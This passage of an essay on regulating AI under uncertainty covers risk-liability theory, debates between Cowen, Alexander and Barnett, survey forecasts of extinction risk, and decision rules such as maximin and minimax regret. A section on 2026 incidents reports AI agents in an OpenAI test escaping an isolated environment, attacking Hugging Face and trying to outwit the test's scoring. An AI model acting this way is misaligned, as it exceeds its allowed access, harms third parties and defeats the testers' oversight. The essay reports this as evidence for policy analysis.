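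Philosophers disagree about the rule too. David McCarthy has suggested that compensation rests on a basic norm that people are liable for imposing risks on others. Stephen Perry and Arthur Ripstein have criticised closely related ideas as incompatible with negligence law. Handfield and Pisciotta defend McCarthy's theory against this criticism in *Is the Risk–Liability Theory Compatible with Negligence Law?*

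The traditional rule helps the developer less than it might seem. Negligence law decides who must pay after harm occurs, whereas the regulator decides what may happen beforehand, and the law gives her more room to act. Prosecutors can charge a reckless driver who has hit nobody. In the benzene case, the Supreme Court required the workplace-safety agency to demonstrate a significant risk, but not to show that workers were already sick. Adler thinks that decision encouraged regulators to rely on frequentist risk, and he finds no justification for that practice.

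A court can rule on a medical-monitoring claim, in which a healthy person sues for the price of medical tests, without deciding whether risk is a harm. Suppose a worker has breathed a factory's solvent for ten years and feels well, but her doctor recommends a kidney test every year. If she sues the factory, a court could award her the price of the tests because the bill is a loss she already has. Bowen makes the same distinction in the roulette case. When Target hears what happened, she may lose sleep, buy a lock or move out. Those harms are consequences of the risk and are separate from the risk itself.

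Uncertainty about a risk can leave people worse off even if no accident ever happens. Suppose a company wants insurance that pays $10 million if its product causes a disaster. An underwriter who puts the chance at 1 in 10,000 needs $1,000 to cover the expected loss, and one who puts it at 1 in 100 needs $100,000. With no records to show which estimate is right, the company may have to pay the higher price or go without cover. A hospital may put off buying diagnostic software for two years because it can't tell whether the regulator will withdraw it, and some patients will go undiagnosed in the meantime.

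Step 2 is therefore too sweeping. The developer can repair it by saying that the costs of uncertainty are a reason to reduce uncertainty, and only sometimes a reason to restrict the technology. Testing the solvent would lower the premium, and so would banning it, but a ban would deprive the factory of the solvent. A restrictive default can also produce the same costs if nobody knows what a developer must show to get permission, since investors then hold back for fear of the regulator rather than the product.

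### Cowen's radical uncertainty and Alexander's reply

The economist Tyler Cowen makes a related argument about AI in *There Is No Turning Back on AI* (2023). Nobody foresaw what fire, the printing press or fossil fuels would bring, he argues, and nobody can foresee the effects of advanced AI either. He recommends "radical agnosticism", the view that every specific scenario, including human extinction, is pretty unlikely. He thinks pessimists sound so persuasive because destroying is easier than creating, so a story in which everything ends is short and clear, while it is hard to describe how a changed world would hold together. He also argues that people get gloomier the longer they reason about the future from scratch.

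The developer claims that uncertainty is not a harm, whereas Cowen claims that it prevents people worried about a risk from establishing a harm. His claim supports allowing a technology by default only if those people have the burden of proof, and he thinks they do. In *My Russ Roberts podcast on AI risk* (2023), he argues that they need to make a more convincing case and are too willing to reduce freedom and strengthen the state over a risk that is far from certain.

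The blogger Scott Alexander replied to Cowen in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, published on his blog Astral Codex Ten ("MR" is Cowen's blog, Marginal Revolution). The fallacy is to argue that because a situation is completely uncertain, it will be fine. Alexander puts the chance of extinction from AI at 33 percent, so he too thinks things will probably turn out well, but he objects to using uncertainty as the reason to expect it. He then considers three possible better versions of Cowen's argument.

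One argument is that things very rarely threaten to kill all of humanity, so without strong evidence we should keep to that low base rate. Alexander imagines astronomers spotting an alien starship a hundred miles long on its way to Earth. Nobody has a base rate for that, and he thinks nobody has one for machines more intelligent than people. Any rate we made up would depend on the comparison we chose. Perhaps a hundred major inventions have appeared since farming began, and none killed everyone, which suggests a rate of about zero. But in the dozen or so cases in which a more intelligent human species succeeded an earlier one, the earlier one disappeared, which suggests a rate of about 100 percent. Choosing between these comparisons requires the kind of argument that the base rate was meant to replace.

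Another version of the argument is that extinction is only one of many possible futures, so if there are a hundred, its chance is 1 percent. The aliens might be scientists, or missionaries, or all dead, or short of uranium. Alexander answers that the result depends on how finely someone divides the list of possibilities. Anyone who thinks of another hundred harmless stories about the aliens can halve the estimated danger without changing anything about the ship.

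The last version of the argument is that if nobody can prove a scenario, we should treat its chance as zero. Alexander compares this with the start of the coronavirus pandemic, when, by his account, doctors announced that there was no evidence that the virus spread between people. There was no evidence against it either, because nobody had studied the question. He thinks people in this position have to make a best guess, and he complains that Cowen doesn't give one. Cowen's phrase "distant possibility" could mean 33 percent, 1 percent, or the 5 to 10 percent that Alexander takes to be the median AI researcher's view.

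These answers are good, but Alexander's own rule for total ignorance has the fault he finds in counting scenarios. He says that someone who knows nothing at all about a statement, such as "bloxors are greeblic", should give it a probability of 50 percent. The rule gives 50 percent to each of the statements that AI will kill everyone, that it will bring a golden age and that it will change very little. These add up to 150 percent, although at most one of the statements can be true. He needs the rule only to argue that anyone with a different figure should give a specific argument for it, and that applies to his 33 percent as much as to Cowen's vaguer number.

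Alexander also leaves out a step in Cowen's argument that does not depend on the fallacy. Cowen expects someone to ask whether he would board a plane if he had no idea whether it could land safely. He answers that staying on the ground is not an option, because the calm period in which most living Americans grew up is ending whatever happens with AI. If he is right, a regulator who holds back a technology is choosing a different uncertain future and can't assume it will resemble the past.

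That is a fair reply to anyone who thinks restriction is a return to normal, but it doesn't show that releasing the model next month is better than releasing it in the autumn. Cowen also expects AI to do considerably more good than harm, and he hopes it will help with other existential risks and prolong American power. But if nobody can foresee a technology's long-run harms, it is hard to see how anyone can foresee its long-run benefits.

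Cowen's historical examples are also all cases of path uncertainty. Nobody could have predicted the effects of printing, because they depended on what people chose to print. But a commenter on *Response to Tyler Cowen's Existential risk*, who is optimistic about controlling AI, observes that engineers can predict that a particular nuclear plant design might melt down. Some predictions about a finished AI model can be made in the same way, and Cowen's agnosticism is out of place for those.

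### Whether ignorance favours delay or speed

If uncertainty is not a reason to go ahead with a technology, it may not be a reason to wait either. In a February 2025 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Matthew Barnett disputed the usual moral case for delaying AI. When a commenter suggested that the high stakes made it prudent to err on the side of delay, Barnett asked why delay should be the default. If nobody has evidence about the values that future AI systems will have, he argued, those values might turn out worse than ours or better, and if they were better, delay would risk entrenching inferior human values. He concluded that, without evidence, acceleration is as reasonable a default as delay. He added that a slight lean towards delay, say 51 percent to 49, would be too fragile a basis for a pause.

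This is a good objection to anyone who thinks ignorance automatically favours a restrictive default. But it shows only that the two mistakes may be equally likely, and one may be worse than the other. On the regulator's earlier figures, a mistaken release is about a hundred times as bad as a mistaken delay, so she should delay even if she thinks release is quite unlikely to be the mistake.

*Big Bang, Low Bar*, by the philosopher Huw Price (2023), takes its name from the principle that unequal burdens of proof are justified when one kind of error is worse than another. Hospital emergency rooms accept many false alarms to avoid missing a heart attack, and criminal courts let some guilty people go to avoid convicting the innocent. For AI that might kill everyone, Price suggests that the acceptable risk should be no higher than that of a commercial flight, which he puts at about 1 serious accident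 in 10 million. He concludes that people who want to set the danger aside have a much harder case to make. He counts the harm from wrongly ignoring a danger but hardly mentions the harm from acting on a false alarm.

Barnett's reply is largely about the people who could die because of a delay. He supposed that AI had a 2 percent chance of causing an existential catastrophe, which he treated as everyone's death, and that a ten-year pause would halve that chance. About 68 million people would die in each year of the pause. If AI-driven medicine could have saved them, the pause would lead to 680 million deaths, or 8.3 percent of the world's population, to remove a 1 percent chance of death for everyone. On these assumptions, a pause has to reduce the risk by about 0.83 percentage points a year to save as many lives as it loses. The commenter he was answering broadly accepted this calculation,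 provided that future generations count for nothing, but expected a pause to reduce the risk by notably more than one point a year.

The assumption about medicine is generous. Another commenter, on a later post of Barnett's, said that even a drug AI invented overnight would take at least about seven years to win approval. If AI could save only one in ten of the people who die during the pause, the break-even figure drops to about 0.08 points a year. Counting future generations would lower it much further. Barnett resists this last adjustment because he thinks AI systems that replaced humanity would probably build a civilisation of their own, so the future would not be empty.

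His calculation also shows that "irreversible" has two meanings. Deaths during a pause are permanent, so in that sense a mistaken delay is as irreversible as a mistaken release. But after a six-month delay the regulator can still allow the model's release, whereas she can't undo a catastrophe or recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded. Models of irreversible investment assign a value to keeping such choices open. So delay and acceleration are not symmetrical, at least when the delay is short. A long pause may be harder to reverse, because a temporary ban may become permanent, or a less careful competitor may take over the market in the meantime. Barnett's worry about entrenched values has some force against a pause that nobody can end, but very little against a six-month delay.

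Barnett (2026), in *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI*, goes beyond the symmetry argument and defends a permissive default, "a presumption of liberty, not caution". Equal ignorance supports this presumption no better than the opposite one, but he gives other reasons for it. He argues that caution on the scale of a whole society requires coercion, and that planes, lifts and anaesthesia became safer because people used them widely and fixed what went wrong. This is a good description of technologies whose early failures were small enough to learn from, but the two sides disagree partly about whether AI's early failures will be that small.

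He doesn't treat the presumption as absolute. He says a one-year delay that cut the risk of extinction by ten percentage points would clearly be worth it, but a ten-year delay that cut it by one point would not. By his earlier calculation, the regulator's six-month hold would have to cut the risk by about 0.4 points to be worth it, and she can't tell whether it does without some estimate of the risk.

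## Whether the risks of advanced AI can be estimated

A regulator can use a threshold of 0.4 percentage points only if somebody can estimate the risk it applies to. Some people close to the technology offer figures. In September 2026 Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate who helped invent the methods behind modern AI, told the BBC that a 10 percent chance of AI killing everyone within a decade "seems not an unreasonable estimate". In the same interview he said that nobody "knows how to estimate it", according to International Business Times Australia's *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (2026). Evan Hubinger, who works at the AI company Anthropic on keeping its systems in line with human values, puts the chance above 10 percent, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). These estimates may be right, but a regulator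 who holds back a product because of one has to explain where it came from.

### Three ways to justify a probability

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, the computer scientists behind the newsletter AI as Normal Technology, think nobody can justify a probability of human extinction from AI well enough to guide policy. In their 2024 essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they argue that a state needs reasons its citizens could not reasonably reject before it limits their freedom. A forecaster can offer three kinds of reason for a probability, and they think all three fail in this case.

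One way to estimate a risk is by induction from past cases. A car insurer looks at accidents among similar drivers. It has to choose which drivers count as similar, but a different choice might change the estimate by only 20 percent or so. For AI, people have proposed comparisons with animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that none of these is evidence about whether people will build a superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

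Scientists can use theory to estimate the risk of an event that nobody has recorded. No recorded asteroid impact has ruined harvests worldwide, but scientists have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate from them to the frequency of large ones. Data from nuclear tests help them estimate how large an impact would have to be to darken the sky. AI has no equivalent theory, because the unknowns concern technical progress and government rather than a physical system.

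The remaining method is personal judgment. Narayanan and Kapoor's main evidence on it is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which they consider the best exercise of its kind. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes how 89 experts and 80 "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-term predictions, spent four months of 2022 forecasting threats to humanity. The organisers rewarded them for accuracy and for giving reasons that improved other people's forecasts.

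The median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3 percent. A quarter of the experts said 12 percent or more, and a quarter said 0.25 percent or less. The median superforecaster said 0.38 percent, and a quarter of them gave figures too close to zero to see on the institute's graph. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that a high expert estimate and a low superforecaster estimate therefore differ by a factor of at least 100, even though the participants had spent months trying to persuade each other.

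Narayanan and Kapoor argue that track records can't show whose judgment to trust about rare events. They imagine one forecaster who always gives the true probability and another who does the same but never goes below 1 percent, and so exaggerates every smaller risk. If the two answered different sets of questions, with true probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1, it would take roughly a hundred million forecasts to show reliably that the first is better, even under the logarithmic rule, a standard way of scoring forecasts that is fairly sensitive to such errors.

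That number depends heavily on the two forecasters answering different questions, because luck then outweighs the small difference in their skill. If both answered the same questions, about a thousand with true chances below 1 percent would be enough to tell them apart. The second forecaster would expect about ten of those events to happen, and only about five would. However, the tournament had only 172 questions, and skill at predicting ordinary rare events may not carry over to extinction. The practical conclusion therefore holds, but the claim that the error is undetectable in principle is wrong.

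Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the guesses run high. People who believe AI will transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers. The logarithmic scoring rule also imposes an infinite penalty on anyone who assigns zero probability to an event that then happens, so an unsure forecaster does better to pick a figure near the top of her range. Narayanan and Kapoor decline to examine reasons the guesses might run low, because they think the people who want restrictions must justify their estimates. They have therefore assumed a permissive default before weighing the numbers. Someone who starts from a restrictive default could demand the same scrutiny of the superforecasters' estimate of 0.38 percent.

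### Which way a policy moves the risk

Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to adopt policies that would help on balance even if the risk of extinction from AI is negligible. They oppose restrictions on AI development, which they call unnecessary and likely to *increase* that risk. This last claim fits badly with the rest of their essay. One reader asked in the comments whether the uncertainty applies in both directions, since it is hard to see how anyone could know that a restriction would raise a risk nobody can estimate. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument supports only the weaker claim that nobody knows whether a given restriction would raise or lower the risk. A licence requirement might give researchers time to find a dangerous flaw, or it might give a less careful company the lead.

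Another reader explained why this problem is worse for AI than for asteroids. Astronomers can calculate the chance of an impact if nobody tries to prevent it, and then ask how much a deflection mission would help. But AI exists only because people build it, and companies already try to make their products controllable because customers want that, so there is no natural "do nothing" case with which to compare a policy.

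A model can produce estimates of the risks of advanced AI from assumed inputs. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) does this for rival AI developers who either race or agree to pause. If AI's "takeoff", a period of very fast improvement, would last 18 months at full speed, racing ends in catastrophe 80 percent of the time in this model, and a two-year pause that both sides honour cuts the figure to 6.7 percent. If the takeoff would last 36 months, the figures are 87 percent and 26.1 percent. The pause reduces the risk in both cases, so anyone who accepts the model's structure learns the direction of the effect. But the risk that remains after the pause is almost four times as large in the second case, and nobody can measure how long a takeoff lasts because none has been observed.

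### Tokson's reply

Law professor Matthew Tokson (2024) replied to Narayanan and Kapoor's essay in *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation*. He argues that their principle, that the state should not restrict freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs, would invalidate a large share of existing law. He adds that governments have regulated in response to climate change, pandemics and genetic modification without exact probabilities, though he concedes that AI is currently more uncertain than any of these. His precedents refute the view that regulation must wait for exact figures, but Narayanan and Kapoor object that the available figures for AI have no basis at all, which isn't true of climate forecasts.

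Tokson's better argument is that the extinction scenario has three parts, each with precedents. Somebody must build an AI that surpasses people in general ability, it must pursue aims that conflict with ours, and the conflict must end in our extinction. For the first part, forecasters can look at the games and tests in which AI already beats people. For the second, they can look at systems that have behaved in ways their makers did not want, such as one that was supposed to sort data quickly and deleted it all. For the third, Tokson cites the species that people and invasive animals have wiped out. Forecasters can then multiply the three probabilities.

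Splitting the problem helps the regulator. Her two specialists may agree that very capable AI is coming and disagree only about whether people could keep control of it, in which case she knows which research to fund. She can also update the estimate when new evidence about one part appears, without starting again. But each part still requires choosing a comparison. People have exterminated many species, protected some and never noticed others, and Tokson doesn't say which of these cases an AI would resemble or give a numerical estimate.

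When an estimate of AI risk is the product of several probabilities, the uncertainty in each one compounds. Suppose the plausible range is 50 to 90 percent for the first step, 5 to 50 percent for the second and 1 to 50 percent for the third, each given that the earlier steps have happened. The lowest product is 0.5 × 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.025 percent, and the highest is 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 22.5 percent, which is 900 times as large. If the errors were independent, they would rarely all point the same way, and the realistic spread would be nearer a factor of 100. They probably aren't independent, though, because someone who overestimates AI's abilities is likely to overestimate all three probabilities.

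The regulator might average the estimates, but the result depends on which average she uses. In *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, an entry in an essay contest about AI forecasts, Bates accounted for the uncertainty in each part of a scenario and estimated a 1.6 percent risk of catastrophe from uncontrolled AI. He warned that "means are misleading" when the parts span several orders of magnitude, because a few very high estimates dominate them. In the forum discussion of the essay, a commenter questioned the confident use of the geometric mean, which multiplies the estimates and takes a root, and someone conceded in reply that there was also a reasonable case for simple means.

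The choice of average changes the decision for the regulator whose specialists said 1 in 10 and 1 in 10,000. The simple mean of their estimates is about 5 percent, and the geometric mean is about 0.32 percent. If an accident would cost $10 billion, the expected loss is about $500 million using the simple mean and $32 million using the geometric mean. The benefits were worth $100 million, so she would hold the model back if she used the simple mean and release it if she used the geometric mean.

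### What the larger surveys found

Surveys of researchers cover many more people than the tournament did. AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers about the future of their field since 2016, and it published its latest results, collected in December 2024, in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on a Hungarian business site, the project wrote to 19,874 addresses of people who had published at six leading venues in 2023. It received 2,052 replies, about 10 percent, and analysed 1,580 of them. The median researcher put the chance that AI causes human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power at 10 percent, and the average estimate was 18.3 percent. Across three versions of the question, 51 percent of respondents gave at least 10 percent.

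*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that in the previous round, in 2023, the median answer to the same question was 5 percent and the average was 16.2 percent. AI Impacts randomly assigns different wordings to check whether they affect the answers, and its *FAQ* reports that the 2023 median was 5 or 10 percent, depending on the wording. Tokson wrote that a majority of AI experts gave 10 percent or more, but at that time this was true for some wordings at most.

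Question wording matters far more for dates. In the latest round of the AI Impacts survey, the median respondent gave 2042 as the year by which machines would have a 50% chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people. For the automation of every occupation, the answer was 2098. The two dates are hard to reconcile, since an occupation consists of tasks.

Nobody knows what the nine-tenths who did not reply would have said. If their answers to the extinction question had averaged 5 percent, the overall average would have been about 6 percent instead of 18. Nonresponse could instead have lowered the average, because AI Impacts thinks researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, as Portfolio reports. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that such surveys may attract people who are optimistic about what the field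 can achieve. Self-selection can be extreme, as when the audience at a public event on AI risk at Harvard gave an average of 50.5 percent before the discussion began.

The Forecasting Research Institute has since set up a panel that answers new questions every few months. For the survey of May and June 2026, described in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, it asked about an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. It asked separately about a world in which AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant (slow progress) and one in which it matches or beats the best people at mental and physical tasks (rapid progress). The median expert gave these chances:

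| AI progress by 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Conditional figures like these are more useful to a regulator than a single number, because she can watch which of the two scenarios is developing. The figures still include guesses about what regulators will do. Panel members disagreed about whether smaller disasters would force governments to take protective measures before anything killed a tenth of humanity.

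Estimates also depend on how bad an event has to be to count. The same experts gave a 62 percent chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports much gloomier judgments from 272 experts surveyed in three rounds in late 2025. They thought that if governments and companies carried on as usual, 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk each had a more than 10 percent chance by 2030 of causing a catastrophe, such as a million deaths or $100 billion in losses.

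If 18 risks each had an independent 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe within five years, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 85 percent. That is hard to reconcile with an estimate of 62 percent by 2050 for an event with a less demanding definition. The two estimates conflict less than they would if the risks were independent and sudden, because the risks overlap and some, such as unemployment, do their damage gradually. People may also say "10 percent" when they mean that something is a serious possibility. Even assuming sensible precautions, the 272 experts gave each of the 24 risks a probability above 5 percent.

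### How the forecasters have done

Nobody can yet score a forecast about 2100, but 38 of the tournament's 172 questions now have answers. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, participants badly underestimated AI. In July 2025 AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the best school students. Superforecasters had given that outcome a probability of 2.3 percent, and experts 8.6 percent. Across this and three other tests of AI ability, superforecasters gave what happened an average probability of 9.7 percent, and experts 24.6 percent.

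This is some evidence against Narayanan and Kapoor's suspicion that the risk estimates are too high. The 2026 panel thought rapid progress made catastrophe several times more likely, so people who expected slow progress in 2022 may have underestimated the risk. But even if they underestimated what AI would be able to do, they didn't necessarily underestimate the harm those capabilities would cause.

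The median of the tournament's forecasts was considerably more accurate than a typical individual's, which supports combining many people's judgments. But it was no more accurate than a simple rule that extended the existing trend, and most forecasters erred in the same direction on AI. The institute also found no relationship between how accurate people were on the settled questions and how much extinction risk they expected, so a regulator can't use people's accuracy as of 2025 to decide whose estimate of the risk by 2100 to adopt.

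Forecasters have since changed their minds about AI's progress. METR, which tests AI models, measures the longest software tasks they can complete by how long a human expert would need. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median superforecaster in spring 2026 expected models to complete eight-hour tasks with 80 percent success by 2028, the median expert by 2030 and the public by 2037. The superforecasters had been more sceptical than the experts in 2022 but now expected faster progress. Both groups predicted that the task length at 80 percent success would rise from 1.5 hours in April to about 3.5 hours by the end of 2026, a forecast that anyone can check within months.

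### Hazards that left records in 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of its AI agents, programs that plan and carry out tasks with little supervision. The agents got out of a supposedly isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, investigated at OpenAI's invitation. According to *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, from the Czech technology site SMARTmania, they found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. The agents' main aim was to find out how the test was scored and outwit it.

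This incident is a much better precedent for the second part of Tokson's scenario than a program that deleted its data, because the agents attacked a real company although nobody had asked them to. But the counts, 700 out of 1,200 (58 percent), do not yield a rate as a trial with 1,200 separate subjects would. The 80 volunteers in the regulator's trial each worked alone, whereas these agents were in constant contact, and one agent's decision to attack may have influenced hundreds of others. The incident is therefore statistically closer to one observation than to 1,200.

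To learn how often such incidents happen, the regulator would need to know how many tests gave agents the same opportunity and ended without one. Few governments collect that information. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) assessed 24 countries and found that fewer than 30 percent had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. Without such records, a regulator can learn from an incident that a hazard is real, but not how often it occurs.

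Cybercrime has better records, so forecasters can start from past losses and check their forecasts against each year's total. Americans reported nearly $21 billion in cybercrime losses to the FBI in 2025, about twice the 2022 total. The Forecasting Research Institute's median expert expects $46 billion in 2031 if AI progress is slow and $70 billion if it is rapid. The totals include much crime unrelated to AI, but the $24 billion gap between the two forecasts is a rough estimate of what faster progress would add.

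Both kinds of record concern existing systems. The regulator can learn something from the agents' behaviour in July about models with similar training, but much less about a successor that nobody has designed yet. OpenAI may fix the fault, or a more capable successor may hide the same behaviour from its testers.

### What she can estimate now

The regulator can get usable estimates of what a finished model does under specified tests, and of harms that are already frequent enough to count, such as fraud. The margins of error may be wide, but more testing and better reporting will narrow them. Forecasts of AI's abilities over the next year or two are also usable if she allows for errors as large as those of 2022.

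A regulator can only estimate a range for the probability of a disaster that has no precedent but could happen in a way we can describe, such as an AI-assisted attack on a power grid. Median estimates of the chance of a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity by 2100 run from 2 to 10 percent, depending on how fast AI improves. These estimates are opinions, and the true probability may lie outside that range. The range still shows what informed people believe under stated conditions, and the regulator can revise it when the conditions change.

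Nobody can now estimate, in a way that would persuade a sceptic, the overall probability that AI will end human civilisation or how much a particular law would change that probability. The World Internet Conference's experts say that the conditions that could trigger catastrophic risks "remain insufficiently understood". There are also no estimates for hazards that nobody has thought of.

Even a wide range of estimates can settle some decisions. Suppose a safety test is worth requiring if the chance of extinction from AI is above 0.1 percent. The median superforecaster's estimate of 0.38 percent and the median expert's estimate of 3 percent are both above that threshold, so a regulator can require the test without choosing between them. But if a long ban is worthwhile only above 1 percent, the two estimates lead to opposite decisions.

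## Decision rules when probabilities are missing

Decision theorists have devised several rules for a regulator who cannot estimate the probability of harm, or can place it only within a wide range. An invented case shows how the rules differ. A regulator can permit an AI model, forbid it, or allow a staged release, in which a limited number of customers use it on the developer's servers and she can cut off access. If she does nothing, the model is permitted under a permissive default and forbidden under a restrictive one. The model is either benign or hazardous. The scores below measure the gain or loss to society, with 0 for a model that is never released.

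| Option | Model is benign | Model is hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Permit | 100 | −1000 |
| Staged release | 70 | −50 |
| Forbid | 0 | 0 |

### Five rules on one table

Under maximin, which the mathematician Abraham Wald proposed in the 1940s, the regulator chooses the option whose worst outcome is least bad. The worst outcomes are −1000, −50 and 0, so she forbids the model. The benign column doesn't affect her choice, and she would still forbid the model if its benefits were a million instead of 100.

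Minimax regret also guards against bad outcomes, but it counts missed benefits among them. Regret is the gap between what the regulator gets and the best she could have got in the same circumstances. If the model is benign, her regret is 0 for permitting it, 30 for a staged release and 100 for forbidding it. If it is hazardous, the figures are 1000, 50 and 0. The largest regret for each option is therefore 1000, 50 and 100, and she chooses the staged release because 50 is the smallest.

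Under equal weighting, also known as the principle of insufficient reason, she treats the columns as equally likely because she has no reason to think one more likely than the other. The averages are −450, 10 and 0, so she again chooses the staged release, by a narrow margin.

The Hurwicz rule, named after the economist Leonid Hurwicz, scores each option by a weighted average of its best and worst outcomes. The decision-maker picks a weight between 0 and 1 for the worst outcome, and the best outcome gets the rest. A weight of 1 gives the maximin rule. On this table, she permits the model if the weight is below about 0.03, forbids it if the weight is above about 0.58, and otherwise stages the release. Sinn (1980) lists maximin, minimax regret and the Hurwicz rule as classical rules that need no probabilities.

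Farber (2022), in *Catastrophic Uncertainty and Regulatory Impact Analysis*, recommends a close relative of the Hurwicz rule to American agencies. Officials would have to state which best and worst cases are plausible enough to consider and how pessimistic they intend to be. The arithmetic is simple enough for legislators and journalists to check. But the rule gives no guidance on how pessimistic officials should be, and the choice among the options in this table depends entirely on that.

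A regulator who wants a robust choice looks for an option that does acceptably under many different assumptions, even if it is the best under none. Farber describes a method developed at RAND, in which analysts run a computer simulation on hundreds or thousands of sets of assumptions, find the conditions under which a policy fails, redesign the policy and repeat. If the regulator wants an option in the small table that never loses more than 100 and gains at least 50 when the model is benign, only the staged release qualifies. She then looks for conditions under which it would fail. If one of the early customers could steal the model, the loss might be 400 instead of 50, and she would have to tighten security before relying on staging.

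The same table also shows faults in three of these rules. Equal weighting is open to Scott Alexander's complaint about counting scenarios. If somebody splits the hazardous column into misuse and accident, with the same scores in each, the average for a staged release falls from 10 to −10, and she now forbids the model. Under minimax regret, her choice can change when she gains an option she doesn't take. Suppose she could also launch an emergency defence programme that scores −50 if the model is benign and 60 if it is hazardous. The largest regrets become 1060 for permitting, 110 for staging, 100 for forbidding and 150 for the programme, so she switches from staging to forbidding. Maximin's fault is that it ignores benefits.

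Maskin's *Decision-Making Under Ignorance with Implications for Social Choice* shows that equal weighting and refined versions of maximin and its optimistic opposite, maximax, each follow from a different set of basic requirements. A regulator can therefore defend any of these rules by choosing the requirements it follows from, so logic alone can't determine which one she should use.

### The interval matters more than the number

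Suppose the model has some unknown probability *p* of being hazardous. On average, permitting the model scores 100 − 1100*p*, staging its release scores 70 − 120*p*, and forbidding it scores 0. Permitting beats staging when 980*p* is less than 30, or when *p* is below about 3.1 percent. Staging beats forbidding when *p* is below 70/120, or about 58 percent.

The regulator therefore only needs to know which of three intervals *p* falls in, and the middle one is very wide. Specialists who say 5 percent and 50 percent should give her the same advice. The specialists who said 1 in 10 and 1 in 10,000 would still disagree, but only about whether *p* is above 3 percent, which is much easier to settle than its value. She can also compare how much she would lose by believing the wrong specialist. If she stages the release and the optimist is right, she loses about 30 points compared with permitting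 it. If she permits the model and the pessimist is right, she loses 68 points compared with staging.

In *'We simply do not know'* (2024), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein recommends breakeven analysis for "bounded uncertainty", his term for cases in which only the range of possible outcomes is known. If a cybersecurity rule costs $100 million and its benefits lie somewhere between $150 million and $5 billion, the government should adopt it, whatever the probabilities within that range.

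The boundaries depend on the scores, which are also in dispute. If the loss from a disaster is scored at 10,000 instead of 1000, permitting is best only below a probability of 0.3 percent, but the boundary between staging and forbidding doesn't move. That boundary depends on how well staging contains the harm. If the loss from a staged release of a hazardous model is scored at 200 instead of 50, forbidding becomes the best option above about 26 percent. A regulator deciding between staging and forbidding therefore learns more from testing the containment than from another survey about catastrophic risk.

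The regulator may also reasonably give bad outcomes more weight than a plain average does. Buchak (2019), in *Weighing the Risks of Climate Change*, argues that a policymaker should give worse outcomes more weight without ignoring the better ones, especially when the policy affects future people whose attitudes to risk nobody knows. In one of her examples, a cautious person weights the better outcome by the square of its probability, so a 90 percent chance of a good result counts as 81 percent. On the regulator's table, this moves the boundaries from 3.1 and 58 percent down to about 1.5 and 35 percent. This makes the regulator more cautious throughout, but she still permits a model that is very probably safe, which she could never do under maximin.

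This arithmetic uses the same *p* for every row, which is right for a finished model, but the regulator's choice may change *p* for its successor. In the earlier case, safeguards cut the chance of an accident from 20 to 2 percent. If the developer will build them only when it expects a staged release, permitting scores −120 and staging scores 67.6. Maximin ignores probabilities, so it gives staging no credit for making a disaster less likely. It is therefore a poor guide under path uncertainty, when much of what the regulator can do is influence how the technology develops.

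### When forbidding is dangerous too

The table so far includes no bad outcome from forbidding the model. Suppose there is a third possibility, in which people need the model to avert some other disaster, such as a pandemic for which it would have helped design a vaccine.

| Option | Benign | Hazardous | Needed to avert a disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permit | 100 | −1000 | 100 |
| Staged release | 70 | −50 | −100 |
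| Forbid | 0 | 0 | −300 |

The worst outcomes are now −1000, −100 and −300, so under maximin the regulator stages the release, whose worst outcome is −100. Forbidding the model can still be best on average, but only if it is very probably hazardous and very probably not needed. If the chance that people will need it is above 20 percent, forbidding is never best on average, however likely the hazard.

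The third column illustrates Sunstein's older objection to strong precaution. A regulator who must block anything that may cause serious harm must reject permission, because the model may be hazardous, and also prohibition, because people may die without the model. Even the staged release has negative scores, so she has no lawful option left. Such cases are common. *The Precautionary Principle and the Innovation Principle* (Kaivanto, 2025) gives the example of the phase-out of CFCs. Their substitutes did far less damage to the ozone layer, but some were toxic to laboratory animals, and the substitutes contributed to global warming.

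The objection that precaution forbids every option, including inaction, defeats a rule that vetoes any option with a possible serious harm. A rule that compares options, such as maximin, avoids this problem because at least one option always has the least bad worst outcome. The remaining difficulty is to write a precautionary rule that forbids some options without forbidding all of them.

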